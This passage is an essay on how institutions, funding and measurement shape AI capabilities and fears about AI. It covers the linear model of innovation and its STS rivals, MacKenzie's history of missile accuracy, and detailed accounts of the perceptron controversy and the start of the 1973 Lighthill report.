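# How institutions, AI capabilities and fears about AI shape one another

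## The linear account of technology and its rivals

Artificial intelligence (AI) is both a set of techniques and the work of particular organisations. Agencies and investors pay for it, laboratories build it, researchers write the tests that rank it, and governments buy it or try to restrain it. How much those organisations determine what the techniques become is a question for science and technology studies (STS), the field that studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how society and technology shape each other. Most scholars in the field reject the simpler "linear model", in which scientists discover something, engineers turn the discovery into a product, and society then lives with the consequences.

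The disagreement bears on fears about AI as well as on AI itself. If danger follows from capability, and capability from discovery, then the level of alarm in a given year should depend on what that year's AI systems can do. If funders, test-writers and contracts help determine which systems exist and which of their abilities are measured, alarm may depend on those influences too, and so may the danger. A danger that institutions help shape can still be real, just as a bridge is a social product and can still collapse.

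### The linear model, and whether anyone held it

The linear model has four steps. Basic research yields general knowledge of nature, applied research uses some of that knowledge to solve a practical problem, development turns the solution into a working product, and production and diffusion bring the product into the economy. Later steps do not influence earlier ones. Later writers usually trace the sequence to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research during the Second World War. In *Science—the Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) advised President Truman that new products rest on new principles, and that these come from research "performed without thought of practical ends". He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress", citing penicillin and radar, and asked for a federal agency to fund it in universities, at a cost of about $10 million at first,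 rising to perhaps $50 million a year. Congress set up the National Science Foundation five years later.

Bush was writing about jobs, medicine and defence, so the original model is a theory of how research produces benefits. Applied to AI, it is also a theory of how research produces danger. In this account, researchers discover that a certain kind of program learns well. The discovery leads to a capability, such as finding flaws in software, which is dangerous because criminals can look for flaws too. Institutions then react with rules and safeguards. The popular history of the perceptron, an early neural network, follows the same order, with a loss of funding coming after a mathematical result. The account can be tested because it implies that money should follow technical success, alarm should follow demonstrated ability, and laboratories with very different funders should end up building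 much the same machines.

It is less clear that anybody believed the linear model. The historian Benoît Godin looked for its origin and found little more than a rudiment in Bush. *The Making of Science, Technology…* (Godin, 2009) instead describes three overlapping stages in the model's history. Up to about 1945, scientists and industrialists argued that applied research depends on pure research; J. J. Carty, a vice-president of the telephone company AT&T, called pure scientists "the advance guard of civilization". Between 1934 and about 1960, the sequence came to include "development", a term from industrial laboratories, where it described most of the work. From the 1950s, business schools and economists added production and diffusion. Some people had tried to describe the whole sequence early on. *The Linear Model of Innovation* (Godin, 2011) examines one such attempt, the "research cycle"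 that Maurice Holland of the US National Research Council drew up in 1928.

Godin attributes the linear model's long life to statistics. Governments counted their spending under the headings of basic research, applied research and development, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote those headings into its manuals. Rival models had no statistics to support them. Officials kept reporting spending under the same headings however often critics refuted the model's sequence.

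The historian David Edgerton goes further. In *The ‘Haldane Principle’ and other invented traditions in science policy*, he argues that no serious analyst ever held the linear model, and that academics invented it in the 1980s as a description of what earlier people had supposedly thought. He cites Sir Henry Tizard, in effect Britain's chief scientific adviser in 1948, who wrote that the country's industrial health depended first on applying "what is already known". He also cites Solly Zuckerman, who held the post in the 1960s and had noticed that national spending on research did not correlate with national growth. Anyone familiar with research spending knew that most of it went on developing existing techniques for military and industrial customers.

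Godin answers that Edgerton is right only about the name, because economists and policy writers had been using the linear model to explain innovation since the late 1940s under various labels. Edgerton's evidence does seem stronger on what advisers thought than on what everyone else absorbed from them. The model is also harder to dislodge than a theory because it persists as a habit of storytelling. Edgerton concedes in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons* that it is "embedded in our histories" even though no academic would defend it.

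Bush accepted that engineers sometimes send problems back to scientists. He wrote that science can serve the nation "only as a member of a team", and he credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time. The version of the linear account worth arguing against accepts all this feedback and still holds that technical facts explain most of how technology develops. On this version, money and tests affect when a method succeeds and who gets the credit, but the mathematics and the machines determine which methods succeed at all.

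### Four alternatives

In 1986 the mechanical engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg offered the best-known replacement, the chain-linked model. *An Overview of Innovation* puts design at the centre, where the linear model has science. The model has five paths. First, a firm moves from a possible market through design and testing to production and sale. Second, it uses what it learns at each stage to revise earlier ones. Third, engineers with a problem draw on existing knowledge, and commission research only when that does not solve it. Fourth, research and design connect directly, so a discovery occasionally starts an innovation outright, as with semiconductors and lasers. Fifth, new instruments and products make new science possible.

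Kline and Rosenberg argue largely through examples. People had been riding and improving bicycles for a century without an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle with a rider stays up. Generating a kilowatt-hour of electricity took seven pounds of coal in 1910 and less than nine-tenths of a pound in the 1960s, without any sudden major change in the technology. Chemists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but it stayed uneconomic for some thirty years, until the Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber. Kline and Rosenberg leave out military innovation, which is a real gap for anyone interested in AI, since armed forces have paid for a good deal of AI's development.

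They also take for granted that people can agree on whether a design works. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker did not assume this, and their theory, the social construction of technology, starts from the groups that have a stake in a technology. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (Pinch and Bijker, 1984) applies two ideas from the sociology of science to the history of the bicycle. The first, interpretative flexibility, means that people can reasonably read the same result or machine in more than one way while a dispute is open. Athletic young men found the high-wheeled bicycle thrilling, while nearly everyone else thought it dangerous. The second, closure, is the point at which the dispute stops in practice and one reading becomes accepted. Manufacturers can bring it about by advertising a machine as safe until the argument dies down. Closure can also happen when the problem changes.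 Dunlop proposed the air tyre as a cure for vibration, which did not trouble racing cyclists, and many people found the tyre ugly. According to *The Social Construction*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, it won out when riders found that it made them faster.

This work relies on a rule called symmetry, set out by the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor in the 1970s, under which historians should explain beliefs that turned out true by the same kinds of cause as beliefs that turned out false. The rule is sensible, because people in the middle of a dispute do not know who will turn out right, and "they saw the truth" does not explain how they came to see it. To conclude from it that being right never helps is a much larger claim. Hans Klein and Daniel Kleinman's *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002) raises a different complaint, arguing for more attention to structure,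 meaning the organisations, rules and wealth that shape what a group can do. For example, women who wanted to cycle and firms that made bicycles were both relevant groups, but they differed in structural position because only the firms had factories.

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science, law and policy at Harvard, uses the word co-production for the way knowledge about the world and the institutions that govern it arise together, each supporting the other. For example, an agency responsible for limiting cancer risks from chemicals needs a way to estimate those risks. Scientists develop methods for this, the agency gives the methods authority by adopting them, and it then uses the resulting numbers to justify its decisions. Jasanoff's point is that asking which came first is unproductive. This also limits co-production as an explanation, because if knowledge and institutions always arise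 together, it is hard to say what observation would show that one had more influence than the other.

In the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente's account of technological promises, engineers announce that a technology will reach a certain performance, and funders and colleagues repeat the announcement. The promise becomes an agenda and then a requirement that a laboratory cannot safely ignore, and money and staff follow. The result is a self-fulfilling expectation, a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts because people invest and plan by it. STS scholars also call this performativity. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate, is the standard example because chip firms and their suppliers set their schedules by it. Their planning could succeed only because each doubling was physically possible.

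### Missile accuracy

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, applies this kind of analysis to nuclear missiles and argues that their growing accuracy was not a natural or inevitable consequence of technical change. Missiles seem an especially hard case for this analysis because their accuracy improved so steadily between the 1950s and the 1980s that it looks like technology following its own path. Engineers express accuracy as circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle within which half the warheads would land. For American land-based missiles, CEP fell from about a nautical mile in the early 1960s to roughly a hundred metres by the mid-1980s.

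The missiles used inertial guidance. Gyroscopes hold a platform steady inside the missile, accelerometers on it measure every change of speed, and a computer adds up the changes to work out where the missile is, with no outside signal that an enemy could jam. In the 1940s the physicist George Gamow objected that such navigation could not work over long distances. An accelerometer cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration, so instruments in a closed box in a moving aircraft cannot determine the vertical, and a small error in the vertical grows into a large error in position. Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) met the objection by making the platform behave like a pendulum with a period of about 84 minutes, which the motion of a vehicle over the earth's surface does not disturb. In 1953 Draper's group crossed the United States in a bomber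 under inertial guidance. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Guide for reading MacKenzie* asks students how the problem of the vertical went from "a physical impossibility" to "a technical difficulty". Part of the answer is that Draper taught military officers at MIT, and some of them went on to run the programmes that bought his instruments.

The armed services wanted different things from the instruments. The Air Force came to favour attacks on Soviet missile silos, for which accuracy matters more than explosive power. A standard measure of a warhead's power against a hardened target is K = Y^(2/3) / CEP², where Y is the explosive yield and CEP is the miss distance. Halving the miss distance makes K four times as large, while getting the same gain from yield requires a warhead eight times as powerful. The Navy needed less accuracy because its first submarine missile, Polaris, which entered service in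 1960, was for retaliation against cities, which are large targets. That mission also gave the Navy a role of its own instead of a share of the Air Force's. Its missiles could not threaten silos until Trident II in 1990.

MacKenzie finds the causes in budgets, careers and rivalry between offices. He likens nuclear politics to the politics of any office, and contrasts it with the "misleading simplicities of technological and macropolitical determinism", in a passage that the novelist Ned Beauman (2020) copied out on a blog. He is most convincing when he draws a comparison with airlines, which also bought inertial navigation. Once their systems drifted by no more than about a nautical mile per hour of flight, they stopped paying for further accuracy, and manufacturers competed on reliability and price. The two lines of instruments were closely related and could draw on the same physics, but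 they developed differently because their buyers wanted different things.

Even the accuracy figures depended on choices. American crews tested missiles by firing them across the Pacific, but in a war the missiles would have flown over the Arctic, and critics questioned whether results from one route would hold on the other. MacKenzie drew a curve showing how people's trust in the figures varied with their distance from the work. He goes further and asks whether there is any "sphere of the technical that is genuinely insulated from politics", a line that Loukissas singles out in *Reading Response* (2006).

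The case supports his argument less well over the long run. The Soviet Union, with different institutions and design traditions, also built missiles that could threaten silos. So did the US Navy, after thirty years of having reasons not to. Gamow's difficulty was also real. If there had been no way round it, Draper's contacts in the Air Force would have gained him some years but no missile. Institutions decided who pursued accuracy, for what purpose and how soon, but physics determined both the problem they worked on and the limits on what they could achieve.

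### Five claims that need different evidence

People who say that AI is "socially constructed" may mean any of five things, and evidence for the weakest of these claims gives very little support to the strongest.

The mildest claim about institutions is that they choose which research people do. Cases where two approaches had similar technical prospects but unequal funding, and the one with less money declined, would support it. So would cases where a funder left for reasons unrelated to results and the work stopped. The claim would be weakened if researchers kept going without the money and succeeded at about the same time, or if funders only followed success. Vannevar Bush accepted the claim, and argued for public money because industry, left alone, would neglect basic research. Showing that funders steered a field therefore does not refute the linear model, unless one can also show that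 the field would otherwise have gone in a different direction.

Another claim is that institutions choose how to measure capability. Evidence for it would include rankings that reverse when evaluators change the test but not the machines, and tests whose contents match the needs of whoever paid for them. The official statistics in Godin's history are an example from outside engineering, since their categories outlasted the theory behind them. The claim is weaker if people with opposed interests write separate tests and get the same ranking, or if scores predict how a machine performs at work that no tester had in mind.

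It is hard to show that an expectation fulfilled itself, because a forecast that was simply correct also comes true. The evidence has to show that the forecast spread before results improved, that funding followed the forecast, and that better performance followed the funding. Preferably, it would also include a similar technology that had no such forecast and stagnated. The laser gyroscope may be an example of a self-fulfilling forecast. A reviewer in Books & Culture reports MacKenzie's finding that its dominance in aircraft navigation was largely a self-fulfilling prophecy, an argument MacKenzie makes in the essay collection *Knowing Machines* (1996). Failed forecasts are evidence against the claim that expectations fulfil themselves, especially when the forecasts were well funded. In the 1960s, two governments and much of the aviation industry expected supersonic passenger travel, and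 built the Concorde. By Kline and Rosenberg's figures, its fuel cost per passenger mile was at least fifteen times that of a Boeing 747.

Institutions may also choose which dangers get attention. One test is to compare dangers backed by equally good evidence and see whether they get similar funding and news coverage. Another is to check whether concern rises with elections, lawsuits and new grants when the technology has not changed. If organisations with opposing interests all become alarmed after the same incident, the incident is the better explanation. More than most of the others, this claim can mislead readers into treating a worry's funding as evidence that it is false or true. Funding shows neither, but it does make the amount of concern a poor measure of the size of the danger, and some dangers that nobody is funded to work on may be larger than they look.

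The boldest claim is that one side of a dispute comes to count as right because the dispute has ended (reached "closure"), whereas common sense holds that the dispute ended because that side was right. Good evidence for the claim would be a controversy that stopped without any new result, and in which the losing position did well when someone later reopened it. Another would be two communities that closed on incompatible answers and both went on working successfully. Evidence against it would be closure on the same answer among people with different interests, and stronger evidence would be closure against the interests of the powerful. Scientific realists and social critics of science fought over claims this strong in the "science wars" of the 1990s, which are the background to *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019).

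The physics dispute that Pinch and Bijker used as an example continued after they wrote about it. From the late 1960s, Raymond Davis's detector in a South Dakota mine caught only about a third of the solar neutrinos (nearly massless particles from the sun) that theory predicted. Physicists could blame the detector, the model of the sun or the theory of the neutrino, and different specialists blamed different things. This was a clear case of interpretative flexibility. In 2001 and 2002, an observatory at Sudbury in Canada reported counts that included every type of neutrino and matched the predicted total, which showed that the missing neutrinos had changed type on the way. It is difficult to explain why the dispute closed then, and on that answer, without mentioning neutrinos. A fair version of the strong claim therefore has to be limited to particular disputes in which no such measurement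 was available.

### Technological determinism

The linear model explains where technology comes from, while technological determinism holds that technology develops by a logic of its own and societies adapt to it. People often hold both ideas, but can hold either without the other. In STS, "determinist" is mostly an accusation. Dotson (2015) describes determinism's antidemocratic slant as well recognised in the field, the reasoning being that citizens who believe a technology is unavoidable will not bother to vote on it. AI has revived the question of whether technology drives history. One example in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* is a video lecture of October 2025 in which the US senator Bernie Sanders warns that AI "could wipe out the working class", though he never uses the term "determinism".

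Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI governance at Google DeepMind, defended a moderate determinism in 2015. He thought that scholars had used the word "determinism" to dismiss arguments they should have answered, and he supplied a mechanism, which determinists usually leave out. People try new technologies, and new ways of organising themselves around them, for all sorts of reasons, many of them bad. The states and firms with more effective combinations of technology and organisation win wars and markets, and their competitors copy them, submit or disappear. Eventually the survivors resemble one another, and the outcome looks as though the technology had determined it, although nobody need have intended it. Dafoe calls this military–economic adaptationism.

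The theory is moderate because it leaves the constructivists much room. Dafoe argues that much depends on the scale of the analysis. A historian who studies one laboratory closely will find choices, accidents and quarrels, while one who compares great powers over a century will find that they ended up with similar armies. Both can be right. MacKenzie's missile case fits this rather well. The Navy's indifference to accuracy was a choice when viewed within one service over a decade, but over forty years both superpowers acquired missiles that could threaten silos, in submarines as well as on land.

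Competition selects among organisations only when the rivalry is real, losing does harm, and the technology gives its advantage soon enough for the loser to feel it. An organisation sheltered by a monopoly, a treaty or a patient patron can make its own choices for a long time. Convergence among rivals with different institutions would therefore support Dafoe, as would evidence that rivals which abstained from the technology declined. A competitor that gave up a useful technology for decades without suffering for it would be evidence against him.

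Some cases are hard to classify because people act on a belief about selection before any selection has happened. An AI laboratory might cut short its safety testing because it expects its rivals to cut theirs. If it would have lost its customers and its best researchers by waiting another month, competition forced the decision, much as Dafoe describes. If they would have stayed, the race was a self-fulfilling expectation, and the laboratories could have ended it by agreeing to. An outsider cannot easily tell these two situations apart until a laboratory waits.

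## The perceptron dispute and the first retreat from neural networks

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort patterns from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of theorems about what such machines cannot do. The theorems are sound, but the book's most influential sentence was a guess, and two of the three main research groups had left before the book came out. These facts complicate the usual story, which seems to fit the linear model closely: after the book appeared, funders and researchers gave up on neural networks until the 1980s.

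Most of the evidence comes from Mikel Olazaran, who wrote his doctorate at Edinburgh under the sociologist Donald MacKenzie. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) draws on laboratory reports, published papers, press coverage, letters and interviews with about forty people, most of them in the autumn of 1989. His interviewees included Minsky, Papert and two former Navy research managers. Rosenblatt had died in a boating accident in 1971, and Olazaran found little record of how he reacted to the book. By 1989 neural networks were fashionable again, so everyone Olazaran interviewed knew how the dispute had turned out, and several had a stake in how it was told.

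### Rosenblatt's machine

A neural network is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. It learns by changing the weights. Rosenblatt's Mark I perceptron filled a room at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It had 400 photocells arranged as a square "retina", 512 association units and eight response units, which gave the answer. Each association unit took signals from up to 40 photocells through fixed wires, connected largely at random because Rosenblatt thought the eye was wired that way. Only the connections from association units to response units could change, and each of these had its own motor-driven dial.

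A response unit multiplies each incoming signal vᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results, and fires if the total reaches a threshold θ. During training, someone shows the machine a pattern and compares its output o (1 for firing, 0 for not firing) with the correct answer t. Each weight then changes by

Δwᵢ = η(t − o)vᵢ

where η is a small positive number. If the unit should have fired and did not, its active connections get stronger. If it fired wrongly, they get weaker, and a correct answer changes nothing. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights will do the task, this procedure finds one after a finite number of corrections. The proof gives no help with tasks for which no such weights exist.

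The Office of Naval Research (ONR), which paid for the perceptron, announced it at a press conference in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on a $2 million IBM computer was shown squares on the left or right of its field and identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. It grouped patterns by how much they overlapped on its retina rather than by shape, so it could not recognise a square that had moved to an entirely new place. Rosenblatt said so in print, and complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

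Two other groups were building similar machines. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University made one with 1,000 weights. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract laboratory, Charles Rosen's group used Army money to build Minos, which had 6,600 weights. In one test, his group trained Minos on 75 slides of military map symbols. The projector broke after 75 passes through the slides, when Minos was still getting about five wrong on each pass.

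### The exclusive-or problem

The simplest task that defeats a single unit is "exclusive-or", in which the unit must fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Call the inputs x₁ and x₂ and the weights w₁ and w₂. The unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is at least θ, so each of the four possible cases sets a condition:

| x₁ | x₂ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
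| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first condition requires θ to be positive, so 2θ is greater than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. But the fourth condition requires w₁ + w₂ to be less than θ. No weights can satisfy all four conditions, so training cannot find them.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on. The output unit has a weight of 1 from each input, a weight of −2 from the hidden unit and a threshold of 0.5. When one input is on, the output unit receives 1 and fires. When both are on, it receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off, as it does when both are off.

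Researchers knew all this by 1961, when J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as an example in a review of the field. He added that nobody had found a general way to train the hidden units in the middle. The Mark I can actually compute exclusive-or, because a fixed association unit connected to both inputs can do the hidden unit's work. Minsky and Papert asked the harder question of how much of the retina a single association unit would have to be connected to.

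### Two theorems and a guess

Minsky and Papert defined the "order" of a perceptron as the largest number of retina points from which any one association unit takes input. One of their test tasks was parity, deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, which for two points is the same as exclusive-or. They proved that computing parity on a retina of n points requires order n, so at least one unit must take input from every point.

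Suppose a perceptron of order k can tell whether the number of lit points, m, is odd. Shuffling the points doesn't change m, so averaging the perceptron's weighted sum over every shuffle still gives a correct test. This average depends only on m, and it is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It has to be below the threshold when m is 0, at or above it when m is 1, below it again when m is 2, and so on up to n, the total number of points. A polynomial that crosses the same level n times must have a degree of at least n, so k must be at least n.

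Another task was connectedness, deciding whether the lit points form a single figure. If each association unit receives input from only a small patch of the retina, this task leads to the same contradiction as exclusive-or. Minsky and Papert drew a long figure in two pieces, with ends too far apart for any unit to cover both. Changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both separates them again. Each change alone would have to raise the weighted sum to the threshold, while both together would have to leave it below, which is impossible. An ordinary computer program can solve either problem with a simple routine.

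These proofs covered machines with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert wrote little more than a paragraph about machines with several layers. They saw no reason to think the perceptron's virtues would carry over, and their "intuitive judgement" was that the extension was "sterile". They thought the question important, however, and invited others to confirm or refute them. Many readers took as a finding what Minsky and Papert had fairly presented as a hunch.

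David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970, disputing the importance of the theorems but not the theorems themselves. He pointed out that people cannot see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots, and that Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception. Dobson and Mosteirin's *perceptron* (2025), a book made up largely of poems, reprints a 1960 remark in which Rosenblatt described much the same aim, to understand how human learning operates. In Block's view, failing at parity made the perceptron more like a person. The dispute is an example of interpretative flexibility, because the same result had two reasonable readings.

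Block's defence was weaker on the related problem of separating an object from its background, which people do constantly but the perceptron could not do. Rosenblatt himself had listed this problem in 1962 among the "most baffling impediments" to progress.

### The retreat before the book

By 1965 or 1966 the field was already in crisis. Widrow told Olazaran that his group had worked on training several layers and "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". He moved to adaptive antennas, which worked at once, and engineers at Bell Laboratories put his learning rule into telephone equipment. The SRI group left the field when its funding ended in 1966. Nils Nilsson, its main theorist, thought the group had gone about as far as it could. It hired one of Minsky's students to teach it LISP, the language of symbolic AI, whose programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and then built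 a mobile robot called Shakey. Only Rosenblatt's group persisted, with plans for a perceptron called Tobermory that would see, hear and speak.

Minsky and Papert still had some influence on the retreat. Minsky had published criticisms of perceptrons in 1961 and argued with Rosenblatt at conferences, and Minsky and Papert's main arguments were circulating by the middle of the decade. Olazaran therefore calls the book a last push. But the three groups had built different machines, at least two of them with money from different armed services, and all three got stuck on training more than one layer, which is good evidence of a real technical obstacle.

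### Money and computers

Institutions had more influence on where researchers went next. Marvin Denicoff, a research manager at ONR, recalled that his office had $40,000 or $50,000 to give, while the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA provided most of the money for American AI in the decade from 1964, and concentrated it on symbolic research at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University. SRI's robot project also got ARPA money, but Rosen said it took a year and a half or more to persuade officials, some of whom disliked perceptrons.

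The favoured centres also had privileged access to computers. SRI's neural network group did not get one for its experiments until June 1964, four years into its Army contract. A symbolic researcher could test an idea by rewriting a program, while the SRI group had to build new hardware. Under those conditions, symbolic AI would probably have produced results faster even if the two approaches had been equally promising. Its supporters then cited those results. The editors of the main AI collection of 1963 left out neural networks, saying the field's progress was "barely discernible".

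Papert wrote in 1988 that there had been "some hostility" behind his and Minsky's research, and that they did it partly to stop money and effort going into misguided applications. But Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before their book appeared.

Rosenblatt's colleague Richard O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, a provision in the Pentagon's 1970 budget that limited research money to work with direct military relevance. At a tribute in 1971, O'Brien said that Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow". The amendment may well have ended Rosenblatt's remaining support, but it came too late to have started the decline. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and SRI's funding for neural networks had run out by 1966. The amendment also applied to all military research, including symbolic AI, so it does not explain why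 neural networks suffered so much more. O'Brien remembered grants of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, which is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's figures unless much of the money was for Rosenblatt's other projects, such as experiments on transferring memories between rats.

The Navy's funders gave Olazaran a simpler explanation. Marshall Yovits, who had funded the Mark I, said that Rosenblatt "lived in the wrong period" because the means of building what he wanted did not exist. Yovits thought a large machine would have been pointless even with more money. Denicoff also doubted that money would have made the difference. In his experience, a programme made 80 or 90 per cent of its progress within a few years, and he had often heard researchers say that they would have succeeded with one more year and a million dollars. Both men were defending their own office's decisions, but Yovits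 had championed Rosenblatt and resented the attacks from MIT, so he had no obvious reason to belittle the work.

### The missing method

Useful machines had to wait for better hardware, but researchers could have run small experiments without it. Papert wrote in 1988 that the influential new demonstrations of neural networks "could have been done in 1970 with ease". He meant this as a criticism of how small they were, but it also weakens the argument that hardware was the obstacle. NETtalk, a 1986 network that learned to pronounce English text, had about 18,000 weights, less than three times as many as Minos.

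Researchers in the 1960s mainly lacked a method. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, the error at the output is obvious, but nobody has specified what the hidden units should have done. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a solution called back-propagation. They replaced the all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, f, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Calculus then assigns each hidden unit j a share of the error:

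δⱼ = f′(netⱼ) Σₖ δₖwₖⱼ

netⱼ is the unit's total input, f′ is the slope of the curve at that point, δₖ is the error of each output unit k, and wₖⱼ is the weight from j to k. A hidden unit is therefore assigned more of the error if it has strong connections to output units with large errors. The training procedure passes the errors backwards and then adjusts every weight, much as Rosenblatt's rule did for one layer. An all-or-nothing threshold makes the calculation impossible because its slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined.

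Versions of the idea had existed for years. Rosenblatt used the phrase "back-propagating error correction" in 1962 but had no theory of how such a system would perform. Control engineers had published similar mathematics by 1969. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, took a version to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. Werbos said he offered it as a way round the conclusions of *Perceptrons*, and that Minsky told him it was not promising. Werbos's thesis committee was also unenthusiastic, and he ended up applying the technique to forecasts of nationalism. Claims to have been first deserve some suspicion, but Minsky himself raised the matter when Olazaran asked him about funding. He said he had not considered the method practical, because it took about 100,000 repetitions and such procedures usually got stuck.

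### The return of neural networks and the revised history

The revival started before back-propagation. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network in terms from statistical physics, and in 1985 Hinton and two colleagues used similar ideas to train hidden units, though the training was slow. Rumelhart and Hinton belonged to a group centred on the University of California, San Diego, that set out to bring neural networks back into AI. ONR again helped fund the work, and one of its officials later said that nobody at the time was sure it would amount to anything. David Parker in the United States and Yann LeCun in France independently arrived at methods like back-propagation at about the same time.

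Rumelhart's group announced that it had answered Minsky and Papert's challenge. The group could not guarantee that its method would always find a solution, but the method had found one in nearly every case it was tried on. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition of their book in 1988, arguing that such methods perform worse on larger problems and that nobody had proved otherwise. The objection was reasonable at the time, but most people interested in neural networks carried on, and researchers eventually overcame it with far more computing power and data.

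Accounts of the dispute changed along with the field. In 1981, with symbolic AI still dominant, Minsky told the *New Yorker* that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". By 1988 Papert was writing that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that neural networks were universally bad, and that more than half of it in fact reported things perceptrons could do. Papert's *One AI or Many?* treats the standard history as a fairy tale about two sister sciences, one natural and one artificial, that gives him a part. The book partly supports him, since its verdict on networks with several layers was explicitly a guess. But he and Minsky had not been quick to correct readers who took it for more.

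Olazaran's *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) argues that the official history, in which neural networks had to be abandoned, resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution that allocated money and conferred authority. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2020) distinguishes this official history from the one that working researchers knew, but still repeats the claim that the book *Perceptrons* led to "a decade-and-a-half absence of AI research". In fact, ARPA funded symbolic AI during much of that time.

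### Did closure make symbolic AI superior?

Olazaran's thesis makes a theoretical claim that is bolder than his history. He writes that technical superiority is "the result of the closure of the controversy", and therefore cannot be what caused it. The argument over networks with several layers is probably about as good a case for this as anyone will find. Minsky and Papert had one hunch, Block had another, and the argument stopped without a new result. The losing side did well when it got a second chance. Nobody had compared neural networks and symbolic AI with equal funding and computers. Yet in 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted "the absence of specific competing hypotheses" as evidence for their own, even though competing hypotheses were absent partly because the competitors had lost their funding.

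The theory does not work for the single-layer perceptron. The parity theorem was true when neural networks were out of favour, and it is still true now that they dominate AI. Block had strong reason to attack the theorem but disputed only its relevance.

The reopening of the dispute also poses a problem for the theory. Olazaran attributes the reopening to the allies the San Diego group gathered, including physicists, funders and engineers interested in parallel computers. But this doesn't explain why the allies joined, and some surely joined because the networks learned. Olazaran counts back-propagation among the resources the group mobilised. If a working algorithm counts as an ally, the claim that alliances settle disputes hardly conflicts with the claim that technical merit settles them.

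Institutions probably had the most influence over how long the retreat lasted. More money for Rosenblatt might not have produced the method any sooner, since Widrow and the SRI group both looked for it with funding and did not find it. A field that still took neural networks seriously could have learned the method from Werbos in the early 1970s, more than ten years before it did. It is much less clear that useful machines would also have arrived ten years earlier, given how much computing they turned out to need.

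## The Lighthill report and British funding of AI

In 1973 Britain's main funder of university science published a survey of AI that found little merit in the field's central research. Its author, the mathematician James Lighthill, had never worked on AI. Many histories blame him for a decade of poor funding in Britain, which they call an "AI winter". His main target was symbolic AI, the approach that American funders had preferred to neural networks. Britain in the 1970s is a good place to look for an institution that halted a line of research for reasons of its own, because so much depended on this one funder.

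### How the council chose its critic

Britain's two main AI groups were at Edinburgh and Sussex. Edinburgh wanted the Science Research Council (SRC) to buy a PDP-10, the American computer that most AI researchers in the United States used. In September 1971 Sir Brian Flowers, the physicist who chaired the council, wrote to Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids and aircraft noise. Lighthill spent 39 days on the report and charged £12.60 a day.

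Lighthill presented his report as a layman's view, formed in two months of reading and conversation. In *What is science for?* (2020), the historian Jon Agar uses archival evidence to show that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, describes the steer as quite strong and links it to worries about the cost of American computers. Agar also found that Lighthill had held throughout his career that the best research is tightly coupled to practical problems. Anyone who knew this could have predicted his low opinion of robots that stacked toy blocks, so the council's chairman could have shaped the report by choosing him, with little need to tell him what to write.

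Donald Michie (1990) recalls in *Comments on Martin Lam's article* that the council's own computing committee had already recommended more support for machine intelligence in June 1972. Flowers had read the committee's review in draft, and he commissioned Lighthill personally. According to Michie, Flowers never referred Lighthill's report to the full council. Michie had founded the Edinburgh group, so he was not a neutral source, but the committee's recommendation was in print.

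Michie's memory is less reliable on the smaller matter of whether Lighthill asked to see Edinburgh's robot when he visited. In 1973 Michie implied that Lighthill had not. In 1990 he wrote that Lighthill had asked to see it, but had not wanted anyone to operate or explain it.

### Categories A, B and C

The council printed Lighthill's survey with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, in which machines replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a molecule. Category C was the computer-based study of the central nervous system, in which researchers build models of the brain or mind and compare them with experiments. He thought both had clear aims and respectable results, though fewer results than their supporters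 had hoped for.

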